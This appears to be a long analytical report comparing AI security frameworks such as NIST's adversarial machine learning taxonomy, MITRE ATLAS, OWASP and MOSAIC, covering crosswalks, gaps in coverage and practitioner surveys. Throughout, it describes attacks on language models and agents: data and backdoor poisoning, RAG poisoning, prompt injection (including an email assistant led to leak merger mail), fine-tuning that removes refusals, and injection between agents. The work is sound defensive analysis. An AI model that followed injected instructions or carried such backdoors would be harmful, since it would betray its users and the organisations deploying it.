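| Adds bad training data to ruin a model's accuracy | Data Poisoning (.013): exact | Poison Training Data: partial | Data and model poisoning: partial |
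| Plants a backdoor through training data with chosen labels | Backdoor Poisoning (.023): exact | Poison Training Data: partial | Data and model poisoning: partial |
| Poisons data so that the model misjudges one chosen item | Targeted Poisoning (.024): exact | Poison Training Data: partial | Data and model poisoning: partial |
| Publishes a poisoned dataset for others to use | Missing from the index | Publish Poisoned Datasets: exact | Supply chain: partial |
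| Alters a model's weights | Model Poisoning (.011, .026, .051): partial, split by goal and route | Manipulate AI Model, sub-technique for poisoned weights: exact | Data and model poisoning: partial |
| Plants false text in documents that a running model searches | Indirect Prompt Injection (.015): partial | RAG Poisoning: exact | Vector and embedding weaknesses: partial |
| Finds out whether a record was in the training data | Membership Inference (.033): exact | Infer Training Data Membership: exact | Sensitive information disclosure: partial |
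| Alters an image so that a classifier misreads it | Evasion (.022): exact | Evade AI Model: exact | Missing |

None of the eight has an exact match in all three schemes. The frameworks agree fairly well on which attacks exist, but much less on the boundaries between them.

The NIST entry is missing partly because the index is incomplete. Vassilev and colleagues discuss data poisoning in their section on supply-chain attacks, but the index lists only model poisoning for that section. Anyone who built a crosswalk from the index alone would report a gap that doesn't exist in the text.

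The word "poisoning" is also a poor guide to which entries match. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents for a model to read while it answers. RAG Poisoning means planting a false document among them, which doesn't involve training. Kiribuchi and colleagues, in their guide for Japan's AI Safety Institute, sensibly match it to prompt injection. A program that matched entries by name would probably put it with the attacks on training data.

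### How a crosswalk goes wrong

NIST mostly sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, ATLAS sorts the attacker's actions, and OWASP ranks risks. The merger email therefore has two NIST identifiers, involves seven ATLAS steps and falls under three OWASP risks. A table with one entry per cell can't hold all of these, and allowing several entries per cell loses the order of the steps.

Most crosswalks also pair entries without specifying how they are related. For example, Kiribuchi and colleagues match Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips, to NIST's model extraction. In Rowhammer, a program reads one row of memory cells so rapidly that bits flip in the neighbouring rows. An attacker can use it to help steal a model or to corrupt one, but most methods of stealing a model don't need it. The crosswalk therefore pairs a method with one of its possible results. A reader who took the two as equivalent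 might expect a limit on queries, a common defence against model extraction, to stop Rowhammer too.

The errors get worse when software follows a chain of matches, because two entries that each overlap a third may not overlap each other. NIST's clean-label backdoor and ATLAS's entry for poisoned weights both match OWASP's item on data and model poisoning. A program that followed those matches from the backdoor to the weights would treat the two attacks as related, though one attacker contributes innocent-looking training data and the other edits a finished model.

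Crosswalks also go out of date. OWASP numbers its risks by rank, so number 4 was data and model poisoning in 2025 and is supply chain in 2026. MITRE also renumbers techniques, as it did with Publish Poisoned Datasets. Neither change reflects anything attackers did. A crosswalk that was correct when written will therefore become wrong unless it records the version of each framework.

The problem is deeper for governance documents. Dhiman compared the EU AI Act, NIST's general framework for AI risk and an international management standard, and concluded that the usual tables of matching controls are incomplete and sometimes misleading. The Act is binding law, the NIST framework is voluntary advice and the standard leads to a certificate, so clauses matched in a table can still differ in legal force. The Act regulates particular AI systems and the companies that supply or use them, while the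 certificate covers an organisation's management processes, so a certified company could still break the law.

### A better label than "related to"

NIST offers a partial remedy in Interagency Report 8477, which explains how to map one document to another. *AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026), a paper about an ontology for software security, lists five relation types that NIST takes from set theory. These types are easiest to apply to attacks if each entry stands for the set of all incidents that fit it.

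| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | The same incidents fit both entries | NIST's Membership Inference and ATLAS's Infer Training Data Membership |
| Subset of | Every incident that fits A fits B | NIST's Targeted Poisoning and ATLAS's Poison Training Data |
| Superset of | Every incident that fits B fits A | OWASP's prompt injection and NIST's Indirect Prompt Injection |
| Intersects with | Some incidents fit both, and each entry also has its own | ATLAS's Publish Poisoned Datasets and NIST's Backdoor Poisoning |
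| Not related to | No incident fits both | None of the rows in the table above |

Choosing among these labels requires comparing what each entry covers. NIST's Backdoor Poisoning "intersects with" OWASP's data and model poisoning. It looks like a subset, but it includes backdoored image classifiers, and the OWASP list covers only applications built on language models.

Software can also chain the labels safely. If *A* is a subset of *B* and *B* is a subset of *C*, then *A* is a subset of *C*. But if *A* and *B* each intersect with *C*, nothing follows about how *A* and *B* relate, so the software should not infer a link between them.

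NIST's method also has "supportive" relations, in which one item helps to achieve another, and includes a reason for each match. The matches still depend on judgement, and two careful people could disagree about whether one entry is equal to another or slightly broader. The table also has no label to show that publishing a poisoned dataset comes before the backdoor that results from it.

### Attacks in one list and missing from another

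Comparing taxonomies can be useful even when their entries match only roughly, because it exposes gaps. Kiribuchi and colleagues classified attacks by technical method, regardless of the attacker's goal or the type of AI, and then looked for each attack in the NIST index and ATLAS. They found five attacks that ATLAS lacked in June 2025.

| Attack absent from ATLAS | What it is | Match in the NIST index |
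|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Working out a hidden detail about someone in the training data | Reconstruction (.032) |
| Property inference | Working out a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of women | Property Inference (.034) |
| Prompt stealing | Recovering another person's prompt | Data Extraction (.038) |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Retraining a model to change its behaviour, for example to remove its refusals | None |
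| Rowhammer | Flipping bits in memory | Model Extraction (.031) |

None of the five was among the 15 techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE added in September 2025, which concern agents, retrieval and a new form of prompt injection. Cunningham and Dotter don't name the entries that the Secure AI project had contributed by April 2026, so these could include one of the five, but the expansion they describe was in agents and language models. The 2026 additions described earlier, such as deepfake phishing and tampered prompt templates, don't cover any of the five.

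ATLAS accepts attacks that only researchers have carried out, so its rules wouldn't exclude any of the five. They are more likely missing because nobody proposed them. The companies that contribute to ATLAS have been focusing on agents, and few of them are likely to have seen a property inference attack on a customer.

Some of the gaps look smaller on inspection. When the guide came out, ATLAS already had an entry for extracting a model's hidden instructions, and Kiribuchi and colleagues matched that entry to prompt injection. By "prompt stealing" they seem to mean something narrower, such as reconstructing a prompt from the output it produced. An analyst who compared only the names could easily have concluded that ATLAS covered prompt stealing.

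The guide also lists adversarial fine-tuning and code injection as attacks that the NIST report doesn't cover. The report does describe fine-tuning that gets around a model's restrictions, but doesn't give it a number. Code injection, judging from its matches in ATLAS, means code hidden in a model file. The report's 2025 edition dropped that topic, so the omission looks deliberate.

Some of the guide's categories also overlap. Attribute inference, model inversion and data reconstruction all match a single NIST identifier, even though the guide is meant to be simpler than the NIST taxonomy.

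### What software can do with typed relations

An ontology stores relations like these in a form that a program can query. ATLAS already contains some of them, and MITRE also publishes the catalogue in the STIX format. dogesec, which makes tools for STIX data, has analysed the October 2024 version. In that version, each technique is an "attack pattern" and each mitigation is a "course of action". A "mitigates" link runs from a mitigation to a technique, and a "subtechnique-of" link runs from a narrow technique to its parent.

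The company with the email assistant could look up which mitigation is linked to the most techniques in its threat model. Using only the website, an employee would have to open each page and count the links.

That version of the data had no relation for "comes before" or "makes possible", and its list of contents included no case studies. A program could therefore find what mitigates a technique but not which technique usually follows it. MITRE distributed the case studies, with their ordered steps, in a separate file, according to a copy of its documentation on ecosyste.ms. MITRE has since built a knowledge graph, which Cunningham and Dotter describe as an interactive way to explore and query ATLAS. MITRE plans to use the graph as the source for an AI agent that answers questions about the catalogue. Cunningham and Dotter's announcement doesn't report any test of the graph's answers.

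All of this covers ATLAS alone. Linking several frameworks in pairs takes one table per pair, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tables for *n* frameworks. For 31 frameworks, that is 465 tables. Linking each framework to a common hub takes only 31.

OpenCRE, an open-source OWASP project, is such a hub. Its entries, called Common Requirement Enumerations, are neutrally worded security requirements, and each standard's sections link to the requirements they concern. A developer can go from a section of one standard to the linked requirement, then see what other standards advise about it. Volunteers maintain the catalogue, and programs can query it.

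A hub of requirements connects attacks by their defences. If two attacks link to the same requirement, a company can probably address both with the same work, but they aren't necessarily the same attack. This grouping suits a developer better than an analyst who wants to count incidents. Farinha examined the catalogue on 6 November 2026 and found that its links aren't rated by strength and its entries don't distinguish a condition from a practice or a tool. Users therefore can't tell a close match from a loose one without reading both texts.

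### AppSec Core, and how wrong the links can be

Farinha's own ontology, AppSec Core, makes those distinctions. It has 75 objectives (what must be true), 69 practices (how a team gets there), 58 mechanisms (the tools or settings it uses) and 57 artefacts (the evidence that it did so). They belong to ten domains, such as identity and access or the software supply chain. Every objective must have at least one practice and one mechanism, and software can reject any version that breaks this rule.

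Farinha wrote a security manual over several years of consulting, derived the ontology from it, and then checked the ontology against 31 outside sources, ten of them about AI. A new objective normally needed support from three independent sources. Farinha decided on four proposals for changes and accepted three, which added 21 elements but no new domain.

The error rates are the most useful result for anyone who relies on crosswalks. Software linked items from the sources to the ontology when a language model rated the wording as similar enough. Separately, Farinha reviewed mappings that scripts had drafted from rules written for each source. In a spot check of links to objectives, 63% of the automatic links and 17% of the reviewed ones were wrong. The check covered only 30 links of each kind, so the true error rate for the reviewed links could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 34%.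 Farinha also did the checking, and an independent reviewer might find more errors. Even so, the difference is large enough to show that comparing wording for similarity can't replace reading the items.

Farinha's earlier papers reported 100% agreement between the automatic links and outside references in one comparison and 97.5% in another. When Farinha later shuffled the pairs at random, agreement was still 98.2% and 97.3%. The measure counted any shared domain as agreement, and a typical item's links covered about half of the ten domains, so even random pairs almost always agreed. To Farinha's credit, the new paper withdraws the figures as validation. Anyone who publishes a crosswalk with a high agreement score should run the same test.

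The reviewed mappings did better on a harder version of the test. NIST's framework for secure software development lists its own references to other standards, and Farinha checked whether the mappings assigned both ends of each reference to the same main objective. They did for 43% of 138 pairs, far above the 9% for shuffled pairs, though Farinha had used an earlier run of the check to correct some of the mappings.

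The AI frameworks got the weakest treatment. Farinha used only automatic similarity to compare ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy, two OWASP lists and NIST's general framework for AI risk with the ontology. Of their 404 items, 66% got a link, short of Farinha's 70% target, and the error rate above suggests that many of those links were wrong. Several language models and then Farinha reviewed the other 137 items and decided that the existing elements could hold them. This may be right, but Farinha also built the ontology. People can't yet rely on AppSec Core to relate an ATLAS technique to a NIST identifier, and Farinha says it isn't meant to be a crosswalk.

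The ontology may still be useful to developers. In a separate study, Farinha gave a coding agent security requirements derived from the manual and the ontology, and the share of security tests that its code passed rose from 77% to 93%. On another benchmark, the share of solutions that worked and resisted attack rose from 65% to 86%, about the same as with a prompt that warned of every weakness in advance. A plain list of the same requirements might have done as well, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the ontology.

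### MOSAIC

The organisations that write the frameworks have also begun to talk to each other. On 21 April 2026, representatives of seven organisations formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) at a forum that OWASP's AI Exchange convened with the training body SANS. The SANS Institute (2026) lists the seven as OWASP, SANS, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security, CoSAI and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. The Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) gives the number as eight because it counts two OWASP projects separately.

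MITRE isn't on either list, so MOSAIC could agree on definitions that ATLAS doesn't use, although MOSAIC is open to new members. ISO and ETSI are missing too, but MOSAIC's *News & announcements* includes alignment with the international committee on AI standards among the next steps.

Members keep their independence, and MOSAIC doesn't plan to write another framework. According to MOSAIC's *Roadmap*, the work under way in June consisted of shared definitions, a standard "initiative card" on which each member describes its project, and NIST-led coordination on how AI agents prove their identity. The definitions start with "safety", "security" and "risk". Those words cause confusion, but agreeing on their meanings won't settle whether a backdoor is a kind of data poisoning.

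When MOSAIC was founded, the AI Exchange contributed a taxonomy on the OpenCRE platform that links terms and controls across the members' standards. The taxonomy was in beta in April. MOSAIC initially rested on personal commitments, so it set a target of 1 August for a charter that its member institutions would approve. It does not appear to have published a finished charter or an agreed set of definitions since.

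In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, van der Veer (2026), the founder of the AI Exchange, told OWASP's board that MOSAIC would at worst be a map of initiatives and a short list of terms to align, with few participants. At best, the field would speak with "one voice". Van der Veer also asked the board to approve a shared repository quickly, before another member started one, and called this "OWASP's window of opportunity". Coordinating bodies evidently compete for position as well. The AI Exchange also has a stake in the result, because its charter from OWASP includes establishing its own common taxonomy and glossary.

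SANS argues that conflicting guidance leads to real incidents, but the survey it cites as evidence is about skills. In that survey, 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats, and 27% reported breaches linked to those gaps. Teams can lack skills even when all the guidance agrees, and nobody appears to have measured how many breaches began because two frameworks used a word differently.

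### One vocabulary or several?

A single vocabulary would make incidents easier to count, give security teams only one set of terms to learn, and remove the translation errors that Farinha measured. It would most help the incident-report exchange that the Linux Foundation put out for comment in August, because the exchange can look for recurring failures only if members label them the same way.

The frameworks differ partly because their users have different needs. A privacy officer wants to know what damage an attack does, an analyst needs the attack's steps in order, and a developer with a few days to spare needs a short list. Any single scheme would serve some of these people badly. The frameworks are also updated at different rates. A common vocabulary updated on NIST's timetable would have missed most of the agent techniques, and one updated monthly, like MITRE's, would be awkward to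 cite in a law or a contract.

Having several frameworks also makes it much easier to notice an attack that one of them omits. Kiribuchi and colleagues could find ATLAS's gaps because other lists and the research literature had entries that ATLAS lacked.

The case for several frameworks seems stronger, provided that their maintainers agree on names for the basic attacks and publish the links between frameworks. A few dozen shared definitions would be enough for most incident reports, and each framework could still group and rank the attacks in its own way. The maintainers are best placed to write the links because they change the entries. MITRE already includes matches to ATT&CK in the ATLAS data. If it also included matches to NIST's identifiers, with a relation type and a version number, it could correct the links in the same release that moved a technique, and users wouldn't have to discover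 the change themselves.

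## How much of the threat do the frameworks cover?

Finding an attack that all the frameworks miss requires checking each one against a separate list of threats, because comparing the frameworks with each other can't reveal it. Several groups have tried such checks since late 2025, and their results depend heavily on who wrote the list.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

The most detailed comparison concerns multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide up a job and send each other messages. These systems have weaknesses that a single assistant lacks. Suppose the company replaces its email assistant with two agents. The first reads mail but has no other tools, and the second sends mail when the first asks it to. An outsider's message can no longer make the first agent send anything directly, but it may get that agent to ask the second, which sees only a request from the first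 agent. David C's rule about privileges would still help, but only if the second agent could tell that the request began with an outsider's email.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to a NIST request for information, scored 16 frameworks on threats to multi-agent systems. It cites an experiment with a success rate of 41.2% for direct prompt injection and 82.4% for malicious requests from another agent.

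The list has 193 threats in nine categories. A framework scores 3 on a threat if it offers a direct and specific mitigation, 2 if it offers moderate or indirect guidance, and 1 if it offers very little. A framework's coverage is the share of threats on which it scores at least 2. The table shows seven of the 16 frameworks.

| Framework | Threats with indirect guidance (score 2) | Threats with a specific mitigation (score 3) | Coverage |
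|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's documents on agents | 98 | 28 | 65.3% |
| US Department of Defense toolkit for generative AI | 111 | 9 | 62.2% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, from two authors at Amazon Web Services | 114 | 6 | 62.2% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 83 | 19 | 52.8% |
| ENISA's 2023 framework | 96 | 2 | 50.8% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 84 | 10 | 48.7% |
| US Government Accountability Office framework | 79 | 0 | 40.9% |

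Most of this coverage is indirect. OWASP has a specific mitigation for only 14.5% of the threats, and ATLAS for 9.8%. A score of 2 can mean very little, as the lower rows show. ENISA's framework has no guidance on prompt injection or on trust between agents, yet its coverage is almost the same as ATLAS's. The Government Accountability Office published its framework in 2021, before companies had agents built on language models, and included no technical controls. The framework still gets 40.9% because a general duty to monitor a system or keep it secure counts as moderate guidance on dozens of threats.

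### What the score rewards

Nguyen and colleagues also rank the frameworks by a composite score, which gives 60% of the weight to the average score and 40% to coverage. Their published figures fit this formula:

composite = 0.6 × (average score − 1)/2 + 0.4 × coverage.

OWASP's documents scored 1 on 67 threats, 2 on 98 and 3 on 28. Their average score is therefore (67 + 196 + 84)/193 = 1.798, and their composite score is 0.6 × 0.399 + 0.4 × 0.653 = 0.50.

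Coverage enters this formula twice, because every threat that counts towards coverage also raises the average. With a little algebra, the formula becomes

composite = 0.7 × coverage + 0.3 × share of threats with a specific mitigation.

A framework that touched on all 193 threats but offered no specific mitigations would score 0.70, far above OWASP's top score of 0.50. A framework with specific mitigations for half the threats and nothing on the rest would be more useful to most developers, but it would only tie with OWASP. The formula also ranks ATLAS (about 0.40) below the Department of Defense toolkit (0.45), although ATLAS has twice as many specific mitigations.

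According to the paper's abstract, no framework covers a majority of any single category, but this can't be literally true. A framework that covers 65.3% of all the threats must cover more than half of at least one category. The category averages confirm this. OWASP averaged 2.16 on the 19 threats to agents' identity, about 22 points more in total than if it had scored 1 on each. One threat can contribute at most two of those points, so OWASP must have covered at least 11 of the 19.

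The paper's intended claim is probably the one in a chart caption, that the average score of all 16 frameworks stays below 1.6 in every category. Nguyen and colleagues treat 1.6 as the point at which most frameworks provide meaningful coverage. The best category is memory poisoning, at 1.578, and the worst are non-determinism (the unpredictability of agents' behaviour), at 1.231, and data leakage, at 1.340. So the typical framework offers little on multi-agent systems, even though the best ones cover a majority of several categories. The 1.6 threshold is rough too, since an average of 1.578 could mean that 58% of the scores were 2 and the rest 1.

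### A threat list from a language model

Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to draft the list. They first compiled an 86-chapter technical description of agent systems, then prompted the model to look for threats in each component, which produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them, and the team revised or removed those that were redundant, wrong or irrelevant. According to a disclaimer, the threats are plausible but not necessarily confirmed in any product. The paper describes in some detail how the team built the list, but not who scored the frameworks or whether a second person checked the scores.

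The prompts also required the model to explain how each threat differed from the single-agent risks that NIST and others had already documented. This makes sense for a study of multi-agent systems, but the scores therefore leave out much of what the NIST documents cover best. A framework that protected the original email assistant perfectly could still score badly, because the list mostly excludes threats to a single assistant. The NIST score is generous in one respect, however, because it combines the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues with NIST's general framework for AI risk.

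The categories also differ greatly in size. Injection has seven items and non-determinism has 34, so non-determinism counts for almost five times as much in the total. If the model had divided injection into 34 items and non-determinism into seven, ATLAS and OWASP would both have scored higher, with no change to either framework. Some of the non-determinism items aren't attacks. One concerns an update to a speech-recognition model that changes its transcripts.

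Five of the 193 threats scored 1 on every framework. Three concern specialised planning algorithms that few companies use, and one concerns attacks on efficiency settings and limited resources. The fifth is "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", for which no framework could have a specific mitigation.

The ATLAS score was out of date when it appeared in March 2026, because Nguyen and colleagues describe the spring 2025 release, which had 14 tactics. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) counts 16 tactics and 84 techniques in the November 2025 release, by which time MITRE had begun to add techniques for agents. The percentages are best read as a rough picture of the frameworks in 2025. With a better list, documents about agents would probably still score higher than general ones and specific advice would probably still be scarce, but the gap of two percentage points between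 ATLAS and ENISA might disappear.

### Listed threats and tested threats

A framework can list a threat that nobody has tested on a working agent. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates threats people have described from those researchers have tested. It reviews 66 studies and groups the threats into 32 families. For each family, it records the part of the system affected, the boundary the attack crosses, the security property it violates and the kind of agent system in which researchers have examined it. The merger email, for example, affects the assistant's reasoning and tools, arrives through content that a tool returns, and violates confidentiality and the limits on what the assistant may do.

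They then examined 22 studies that had carried out attacks and published code, prompts or data. Sixteen used a single agent and six used several. Of 11 benchmarks (standard sets of tests), ten involved single agents. Most of the tests concerned prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Far fewer covered human oversight or attacks that persist across sessions. The shortage of tests on oversight matters for guidelines that rely on human approval.

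Only seven of the 22 studies tested a defence, and Baek and colleagues caution that this number doesn't show how good the tests were. A study counts among the seven even if its attackers never adapted to the defence, and results from Nasr and colleagues suggest that such tests can be very misleading.

Even when researchers have tested a threat on several agents, its effects may differ if the agents are arranged another way. In one study, agents that worked in a chain, each passing its output to the next, were especially vulnerable to an attacker who intercepted and altered their messages. In another, chains were among the better arrangements for preventing leaks of private data. The attackers had different powers and aims, so the results don't conflict, but a company couldn't use either one to decide whether chains are safe in general.

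"Attack success" also varies in meaning from study to study. Baek and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- The attack changes what the model writes.
- The attack changes the agent's goal, plan or choice of action.
- The attack causes a change in the outside world that someone can verify.

In the merger case, the first would be a summary containing a strange sentence, the second an attempt to call the send-mail tool, and the third the correspondence reaching the outsider's address. A threat can therefore count as tested even though nobody has shown that it does harm.

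The review closely examined only studies with public materials, so a well-tested threat could look neglected if the researchers kept their code private, a limit stated in the review. The benchmarks aren't independent evidence, because 10 of the 11 come from studies already among the 22. The imbalance towards single agents is large enough that it probably reflects the field, but the exact proportions may not.

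Together, the two reviews suggest that most frameworks give only general advice about multi-agent systems, and that there are few experiments on which to base better advice. MITRE could raise its coverage by adding techniques for conspiring agents, but it would have little evidence about which defences to recommend.

### What developers report

Another way to look for gaps is to start with the problems developers have. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), a different team from the one that scored the 16 frameworks, collected more than two million discussions about AI projects on Hugging Face and the code-sharing platform GitHub. They trained a classifier that identified 312,868 of these as being about security. Only 320 of those, about one in a thousand, linked to a CVE entry, so most of what developers discuss never reaches the official catalogue.

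The team read 753 of the posts and sorted them into 32 kinds of issue. Incompatibility between files, software frameworks or packages was the most common group, appearing in 35% of the posts. Security problems with dependencies (outside packages that a project relies on) appeared in 24%. Attacks through a model's input, including prompt injection, appeared in under 8%. The team also found 85 cases of unsafe deserialisation (opening a file that runs hidden code), many of them involving pickle, a common Python format for saving models.

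Nguyen, Le and Babar compared their results with OWASP's list for language models and the taxonomies of Cisco and the AI Vulnerability Database, and concluded that these omit many of the problems developers meet most often. The criticism is partly fair. The current NIST taxonomy, for example, no longer covers unsafe files, though ATLAS does cover malware in model files. But the most common problem on the developers' list, incompatible packages, mostly involves programs crashing. The study counts a crash as a security issue because its definition includes accidents that make a system unavailable. NIST and MITRE deliberately exclude accidents, which is why they don't cover incompatible packages.

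GitHub supplied 97% of the security discussions, but the team sampled about as many posts from Hugging Face, so the combined percentages give Hugging Face far more weight than its share. The percentages also include only problems that developers noticed and reported, and a crash is much easier to notice than a poisoned dataset.

The study's figures on solutions may be more useful to people who write guidelines. The posts contained roughly one solution for every two issues with software and outside tools, but only one for every six issues with models or data. Developers usually know what to do about an outdated package. When a model produces bad output, they tend to change the prompt or add a filter instead of modifying the model.

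### A listed threat without a studied defence

The frameworks can also cover threats that few studies address. OWASP, ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance all list resource abuse, in which an attacker runs up a victim's bill or slows a service down. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies of language models that companies offer as online services. Only five dealt with availability or cost, compared with 53 on getting a model to break its rules. Fifty of the studies proposed defences, but none of those defences was designed to stop resource abuse.

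Companies may still have defences that the review didn't count, because it included only studies with an experiment or a proof, and nobody needs to publish a paper to introduce a spending cap or a limit on requests. Zhou and colleagues also describe their counts for the less-studied subjects as lower bounds. But companies will find very little evidence of how well such limits work against a determined attacker. The review used OWASP's 2025 list, and this risk ranks higher in the 2026 edition, which makes the lack of research more concerning.

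They also found a threat that all seven groups of frameworks and laws in their comparison neglect. A provider, or a company that resells access, could charge for an expensive model and run a cheaper one. Zhou and colleagues state the requirement that this would break as follows. For every request *x*,

*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*,

where *S* is the service that the customer gets, *M*\* is the model in the contract and *D* measures the difference between their likely answers. The bill must also match the published price. No framework requires providers to let customers check either condition, although researchers have found services whose answers differ from those of the advertised model. The frameworks mostly treat the provider as a victim or a defender, so it's easy to see how they all missed this.

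The coding in this review was checked more carefully than in most of the others. A second author independently coded a quarter of the studies, and chance-corrected agreement between the two coders ranged from 0.71 to 0.94. The team still used judgement to choose the studies, and included only a representative selection of those on the most popular subject.

### A perfect score on 133 incidents

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts threats into nine classes and is meant to help companies estimate financial losses. Huwyler tested the taxonomy on 133 cases from the AI Incident Database, and all of them fitted. Misuse accounted for 81 cases (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 and the supply chain for seven. The other six classes, which include poisoning and adversarial inputs, together accounted for the remaining nine.

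A score of 100% is easy to achieve with broad classes, since a taxonomy with a single catch-all class would also have scored 100%. Huwyler's "misuse" class contains both prompt injection, which is an attack on an AI system, and deepfakes, which are crimes that use AI as a tool. A security team would handle these very differently. A stronger test would have compared the answers of two people who classified the cases separately.

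The paper also describes its evidence inconsistently. The methods section gives the period as 2019 to 2025 and lists unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures, but in the results, the cases run from May to November 2025 and misuse is by far the most common. The results do match the pattern in the database's later entries.

### Is wider coverage better?

A coverage percentage is a share of the threats on a list, so it depends on which threats the list's writer included. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to the Model Context Protocol, rates the coverage of NIST's general framework for AI risk as "none". Nguyen and colleagues rated the same framework, combined with the NIST taxonomy, at 48.7%. Both ratings may be reasonable for their lists, but neither measures how well NIST's advice would protect a company.

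People who write a new framework tend to find gaps in existing ones. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which presents Cisco's own framework, criticises ATLAS for its limited coverage of agent orchestration, attacks that combine text with other media, and harmful content. The first two are fair criticisms of a catalogue of attacks. Harmful content is largely a different subject, and covering it more fully would make ATLAS longer without improving its descriptions of intrusions.

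*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) uses a more honest method. It points out that looking for matches to its own categories in other frameworks can't reveal a category it left out, because the table has no row for it. The paper therefore also starts from the 12 risk areas in NIST's guidance on generative AI and looks for each one in its own taxonomy. The taxonomy covered seven directly and four partly, but had nothing on intellectual property, which the paper reports as a gap rather than counting a weak match as coverage.

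Testing a framework against somebody else's list of threats is fairer, but it still counts every threat equally. Suppose a company faces three threats, which cause 90, nine and one incidents a year. A framework that deals only with the first covers a third of the threats, while one that deals with the other two covers two-thirds, even though the first threat causes 90% of the incidents. Weighting the threats by frequency and damage would fix this in principle, but the incident records are too patchy to supply the weights.

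Wider coverage is useful in a catalogue that analysts search after an incident, because a missing entry could leave them without a name for the attack. The case for it is weaker in a document that developers are supposed to read from start to finish. OWASP's top score of 65.3% combines five separate documents, and a developer who reads only the ten agentic risks gets much less coverage. Extra entries also take time to read and maintain, and they can make it harder to find the few that matter most to a particular company.

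A fairer comparison would use incidents that happened after each framework was published, since the framework couldn't have been written to fit them. Two people would separately classify every incident, then check whether the framework recommends a safeguard that would have interrupted the attack and whether the advice is specific enough for a developer to carry out. In the merger case, "block the send-mail tool when a stranger's text is in the prompt" would get full marks, and "monitor the system" would get none.

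## Do practitioners know and use these documents?

Even a framework that covered every threat would help only the companies whose staff read it. Much of the evidence about practitioners comes from six studies, five of them from before 2025. Kathrin Grosse and Lukas Bieringer worked on three of the six. The researchers asked mostly about attacks and defences and hardly at all about documents, so the studies give only indirect evidence of whether practitioners know and use them.

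### A request for guidance

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports on interviews at 28 organisations. All eight authors worked at Microsoft. At each organisation, they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Ten of the organisations were in cybersecurity and 18 had more than 1,000 employees, so these organisations were probably better prepared than most.

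Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems and said they lacked the right tools. (The paper's introduction gives this as 25 out of 28, apparently by mistake.) Only five of all 28 organisations claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst was more worried about phishing and ordinary malware, and said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow were already secure against these attacks.

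The interviewers also asked which of eleven attacks would affect each organisation most. Poisoning got ten votes and model theft six, while digital evasion, researchers' favourite subject, got two. Each of the 28 organisations had one vote, but the published votes add up to 29. An error of that size wouldn't change the order at the top.

The practitioners had asked for guidance, but the idea of providing it through a catalogue of attacks came from Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, who proposed that researchers register new attacks in an extension of MITRE's ATT&CK. Later that year, Microsoft and MITRE published the matrix that became ATLAS.

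### Old threats under new names

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups. Each participant drew the steps of a machine-learning project and marked where an attacker might strike. Two multinationals declined to take part after internal risk assessments, so everyone in the sample worked at a company with fewer than 200 employees.

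Participants often mixed attacks on models with ordinary break-ins. One began by discussing evasion and ended up talking about access keys. Another, asked about backdoors, thought of a malicious Python package. The word also has that meaning in ordinary security, which contributes to the confusion. When Microsoft tested its 2019 taxonomy, it also found people translating new attacks into familiar ones.

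Thirteen of the 15 named an ordinary defence such as passwords or encryption, and the other two mentioned no defence. Eight of the 13 also described something that makes a model harder to attack, but they had often introduced it for another reason. Some, for example, had people checking the system's work but didn't think of this as security. A company can therefore have a useful safeguard that its staff wouldn't list if an auditor asked about adversarial machine learning.

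Seven participants doubted that attackers had the motive or ability to attack their models, and four said that the problem was somebody else's responsibility. One participant, who worked on medical software, couldn't see what anyone would gain by fooling the company's model. Such doubts may be reasonable for some products.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. About 17% had seen someone get around an AI system at work, but only five people described an attack on machine learning. Two of these cases concerned self-driving cars that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. In the most detailed case, workers hired to label training data stalled or sabotaged the labelling because they feared that automation would replace them. The true number of attacks could be lower than five,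 because the two car cases may not have been deliberate, or higher, because nine other replies were too vague to classify.

The questionnaire included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Respondents rated it as significantly less relevant than the real attacks, although some still reported high concern. The lower rating shows that most people weren't simply agreeing that every threat sounded bad.

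The 40 respondents who said they knew about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about the real attacks and reported more safeguards (p = 0.0024). Knowing about the subject may lead people to adopt safeguards, but Grosse and colleagues point out that the cause could run the other way, with worried people being more likely to read about it. The safeguards also included general measures such as documentation and incident-response plans, and the survey didn't establish whether they stopped any attacks.

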